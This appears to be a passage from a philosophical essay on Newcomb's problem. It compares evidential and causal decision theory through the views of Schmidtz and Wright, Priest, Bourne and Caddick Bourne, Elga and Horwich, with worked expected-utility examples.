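Schmidtz and Wright think that agents have to know something about causes before they can tell which principle to use. They imagine someone leaving with the unopened opaque box when a stranger runs up and offers them a thousand-dollar bill. They think taking it is uncontroversial. On their view, people hesitate in the usual story because the causes at work are as hidden from them as the contents of the box. If the box is on a distant stage, the Predictor also works as a magician, and someone is making noise under the stage, then an agent who trusts Nozick's assurance that nothing can change the contents is risking a million dollars.

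In that position, people fall back on a rule of thumb. Someone who eats mushrooms and then falls ill stops eating mushrooms. The inference from "after" to "because" is invalid, but it protects them from some poisons, and they would drop the rule if the alternative to mushrooms were starvation. Schmidtz and Wright think that calculating with conditional credences is a similar rule of thumb, useful when a correlation may indicate influence but misleading when it doesn't. Decision theorists had wanted an algorithm that would give the right answer in every case. Schmidtz and Wright call Newcomb's problem "something like an incompleteness theorem for decision theory", alluding to Kurt Gödel's proof that certain systems of arithmetic must leave some truths unproved. The comparison is loose, since they don't offer a proof.

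The main difficulty for this view is that CDT already allows for uncertainty about causes. Their own treatment of smoking shows how. Say that avoiding cancer is worth M, that the pleasure of smoking is worth K, and that c is the agent's credence that smoking causes cancer:

U(don't smoke) = M

U(smoke) = (1 − c)(M + K) + cK = M + K − cM

Smoking is better only if c is below K/M. If M is a thousand times K, the agent should smoke only if the chance that smoking causes cancer is below one in a thousand, the same threshold as for a suspected influence on the boxes. An unknown causal structure therefore needn't defeat the theory. Schmidtz and Wright answer in a footnote that people with no idea of the odds only appear to calculate, and are in fact refusing to risk a catastrophe for a small pleasure. They may be right about people, but this limits any theory that uses probabilities and has no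 special connection with Newcomb's problem. They are also too confident about the stranger's bill. If the Predictor had forecast whether the person would take it, the offer would be much like Joyce's bank-account version, and in one of the game-show experiments most participants refused the money.

Lewis, a committed two-boxer, once considered a different limit. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024) quotes a letter in which he imagines someone who could spend everything they own on armour before a battle. The armour would greatly improve their chances of surviving, but they have trustworthy news from the future that they will survive. Lewis had "no idea" whether buying the armour was rational. He wondered whether the distinction between rational and irrational conduct depends on something that is missing in such an abnormal case, but he didn't extend this doubt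 to Newcomb's problem. His restriction has a clear boundary, because he could exclude cases involving news from the future without first checking where his theory ran into trouble. Gaifman's ban on reasons that refer to one's own choosing has a similar advantage.

### A demand that nobody can meet

Graham Priest accepts that rationality sometimes demands the impossible. In *Odrzucanie*, the Polish version of a paper on rejection and denial, Priest (2006) derives both answers to Newcomb's problem from the single principle that if an agent knows one of two options will bring in more money, it ought to choose that one. In his version, the visible box holds $10, and an infallible Predictor has put either $100 or nothing in the opaque one. Let c be whatever sum is now in the opaque box.

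| How the agent describes its winnings | If it takes one box | If it takes both | What it ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what is in the box now | c | c + $10 | Take both |
| By what the Predictor foresaw | $100 | $10 | Take one |

All four statements about the winnings are true, so the principle requires the agent to take both boxes and also to take only one. Priest doesn't find this outrageous, because moral and legal duties can conflict with no way to resolve them, and he sees no reason why the demands of rationality should be an exception. He adds in a footnote that an ideally rational agent may be an impossible object, because nothing could satisfy every demand at once. If so, we no longer have to explain why an ideally rational two-boxer ends up poor, because no such agent could exist.

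Critics will object to the word "if". Two-boxers go by what an agent *would* get from each act, and on that reading the second row of the table gives no reason to act. Priest replies that people often reason well with plain "if" statements about things they won't do. "If we don't leave now, we'll miss the bus" is a good reason to leave, and it remains true of people who leave and catch the bus. But staying would also cause them to miss it, so the example doesn't separate the two readings. Another of his examples does. If I read in a reliable newspaper that the Broncos won yesterday, then they won. This is true, but it gives a fan no reason to read the newspaper in order to make the Broncos have won.

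When a principle leads to contradictory obligations, the usual response is to revise it. Priest considers this unattractive because the principle matters so much in game theory. But EDT and CDT each keep a version of it that yields no contradiction in this case, so we lose little by giving up Priest's wording. Keeping his wording has worse consequences, as his reply to a correspondent, Byeong Yi, illustrates. Yi asked him to suppose that the agent could see that the second box was empty. Priest answered that the dilemma remains even then, and that the agent ought to take only the empty box because if it did, *per impossibile*, there would be $100 inside.

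### Losing without choosing badly

Causal theorists deny that the two-boxer's poverty is evidence of a mistake. In principle, a person can be rational and still do badly. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a demon that scans people's brains and tortures everyone who is more than minimally rational. Rational people would do very badly there without having made any error. The post presents such cases as a problem for Yudkowsky's method of judging what is reasonable by who wins.

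Unlike Newcomb's Predictor, however, the demon punishes people for how well they reason. Slezak also complains that Gibbard and Harper's moral begs the question, since if so-called irrationality brings rich rewards, it must be rational to act that way. A two-boxer will answer, as before, that acting that way doesn't bring the rewards. Slezak thinks this kind of answer repeats one of the arguments "loudly and slowly", as Nozick put it.

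Bourne and Caddick Bourne try to explain why the loss feels like a refutation even if it isn't one. They describe a person who walks under a ladder, despite a superstitious friend's warning, because it is the quickest way. The person trips, loses their keys down a drain and sees a car crush their hat. The person hasn't done anything irrational, but looks ridiculous because events seem to have confirmed the friend's warning. The two-boxer with an empty box is absurd in the same way, and so is the one-boxer, who has left behind £1,000 they could have taken. When one-boxers ask "Why ain't you rich?", two-boxers can ask "Why ain't you richer?", and each can reply that what they missed was reserved for the irrational. Neither question gives the other side a reason it recognises, since each side judges by its own standard of rational choice. Bourne and Caddick Bourne conclude that Newcomb's problem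 "is not a test case for decision theory".

This describes the quarrel well, but it makes losing too easy to excuse. Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss a bet devised by Huw Price, in which God offers £100 for correctly betting on heads and £50 for correctly betting on tails. The coin is fair. Satan, who can see the future, adds that the coin lands tails on about 99 percent of the occasions when this person bets. The two sources of information give these expected winnings:

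| | Going by the fair coin | Going by Satan's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | £50 | £1 |
| Bet on tails | £25 | £49.50 |

Price thinks the person should clearly bet on tails, and that a causal theorist who agrees has decided on the basis of a mere correlation, just as one-boxers do. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that a causal theorist can bet on heads, expect to lose and put up with looking foolish. Someone who can't bear to look that foolish may bet on tails without giving up the theory. It is hard to see what loss could count against a theory defended this way, provided it works well elsewhere.

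The seller's game is a harder case for them, because once the buyer has bought a box, they expect by their own calculation to lose 25 cents on it. The buyer can see the problem without a rival standard, so a conflict between two incompatible standards can't explain it.

### Explaining an intuition away

Perhaps the reaction to the case is at fault. In the last scene of Elga's play, Causey and Evidentia ask Neutra which decision rule condemns both of them, and the play ends before she answers. Elga doesn't think anyone should look for such a rule. He suspects that "window-dressing" misleads Neutra and the audience in at least one of the scenes. People who doubt that the outlets contain scanners may also suspect that the device on the ceiling is only a smoke detector. If the professors shared those suspicions strongly enough, both EDT and CDT would condemn what they do.

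The strength of suspicion required is very different for the two scenes. On the utilities invented earlier for the outlets, touching one is better by 1 unit if it contains a scanner and worse by 10 if it doesn't. Let s be Causey's credence that an outlet is ordinary. CDT recommends touching it only if:

1 − s > 10s, so s < 1/11

A suspicion of a little over 9 percent is enough to make Causey irrational by his own theory. Evidentia expects that firing will lower Neutra's total from 19 shocks to 2 if the device is real, and will add one shock if it is a smoke detector. If t is her credence that it is a smoke detector, EDT recommends firing as long as:

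17(1 − t) > t, so t < 17/18

Evidentia would have to be more than 94 percent sure that the device was a smoke detector before putting the gun down became the rational choice under EDT. Mild disbelief in the story can therefore explain why Causey seems foolish, but the disbelief would have to be very strong to explain why Evidentia does. Elga's suggestion thus helps causal theorists more than evidential theorists, whose better reply is that the audience sees the scene from Neutra's point of view.

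Elga is right to ask each side for an error theory as well as an attractive analysis of the problem, but supplying one won't settle the dispute. Two-boxers can say that one-boxers half believe they influence the contents. One-boxers can say that two-boxers picture the choice as if they had looked inside. Both accounts may be true of many people, but explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. In experiments, different wording produced opposite majorities, which suggests that some of these reactions are unreliable but doesn't show which.

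### What an unrealistic case can refute

A far-fetched case can refute a principle only if the principle claims to cover it. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That one failure refutes the claim that the formula always gives primes, even if people rarely try n = 40, though someone who needs only a few primes can still use it.

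EDT and CDT, as their defenders usually state them, are universal claims about what makes any possible choice rational, so pointing out that nobody will ever meet the Predictor does not defend them. The advice to weigh outcomes by their probabilities when choosing an umbrella or a pension is a working rule, and Newcomb's problem is no reason to abandon it. Schmidtz and Wright want decision theory to make only modest claims of this kind.

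A third possibility is that a principle holds by default but can give way to another. Knoks proposes this in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic* for a puzzle about belief, in which a person's evidence misleads them about what that same evidence supports. Two widely accepted requirements then conflict, and Knoks suggests treating them as ideals that can conflict instead of strict rules. Treating dominance and conditional expected utility in a similar way would allow us to keep both despite Newcomb's problem. But we would still have to answer the original question of which one gives way when the agent chooses.

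A counterexample refutes a universal claim only once someone has established it. Multiplying 41 by 41 settles the arithmetical case, but nobody has a comparable way to check that taking both boxes is wrong. The argument from the conflict between the two principles is therefore more secure than the argument that either of them gives the wrong answer. People also form their judgements about choice in a world where acts that go with good results usually help to cause them, and those judgements may be unreliable where this is not true.

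Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that judgements about familiar decisions can't settle which theory is right. The rival theories give the same advice in normal circumstances, so a sensible verdict about taking an umbrella or studying for an exam supports both equally. If he is right, people's judgements are most reliable in the cases that can't separate the theories. Opponents can reply that the migraine sufferer who likes chocolate is familiar enough, and that EDT gets that case wrong. But the case counts against EDT only if the sufferer has no craving or other inner sign that already reveals the coming migraine, and a sufferer like that is less familiar.

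Horwich therefore compares the theories themselves, and gives four reasons to reject CDT:

- It is more complicated than EDT.
- It implies that in some situations every possible act is irrational.
- It contains an arbitrary bias about time.
- It separates what a person ought to do from what they ought to hope for.

Causal theorists have answers to all four. They can say that the extra complexity is needed to tell a harmless symptom from a cause. The man in Damascus has no rational option only if rational acts must be ratifiable, and Joyce holds that he may go to either town. Lewis's formula is stated in terms of what depends on the act, with no reference to dates, so any bias towards the future arises because causes precede their effects. Joyce's Rachel openly accepts the separation between doing and hoping. Horwich's reasons do show that EDT is the simpler theory, but it is again a matter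 of judgement how heavily that simplicity should weigh against EDT's advice to John, who pays to see more red lights.

Neal returns to cases and tries to connect familiar decisions to Newcomb's problem through its impersonal version, in which a single forecast covers a whole population. He thinks the debate has long been deadlocked because people don't picture the problem concretely, and he expects common sense to favour two-boxing once they do. In one everyday example, voting in a large election, he concludes that under the usual assumptions a person should stay at home. He notes that those assumptions exclude most people's actual motives for voting, which makes the example much less familiar than it first appears.
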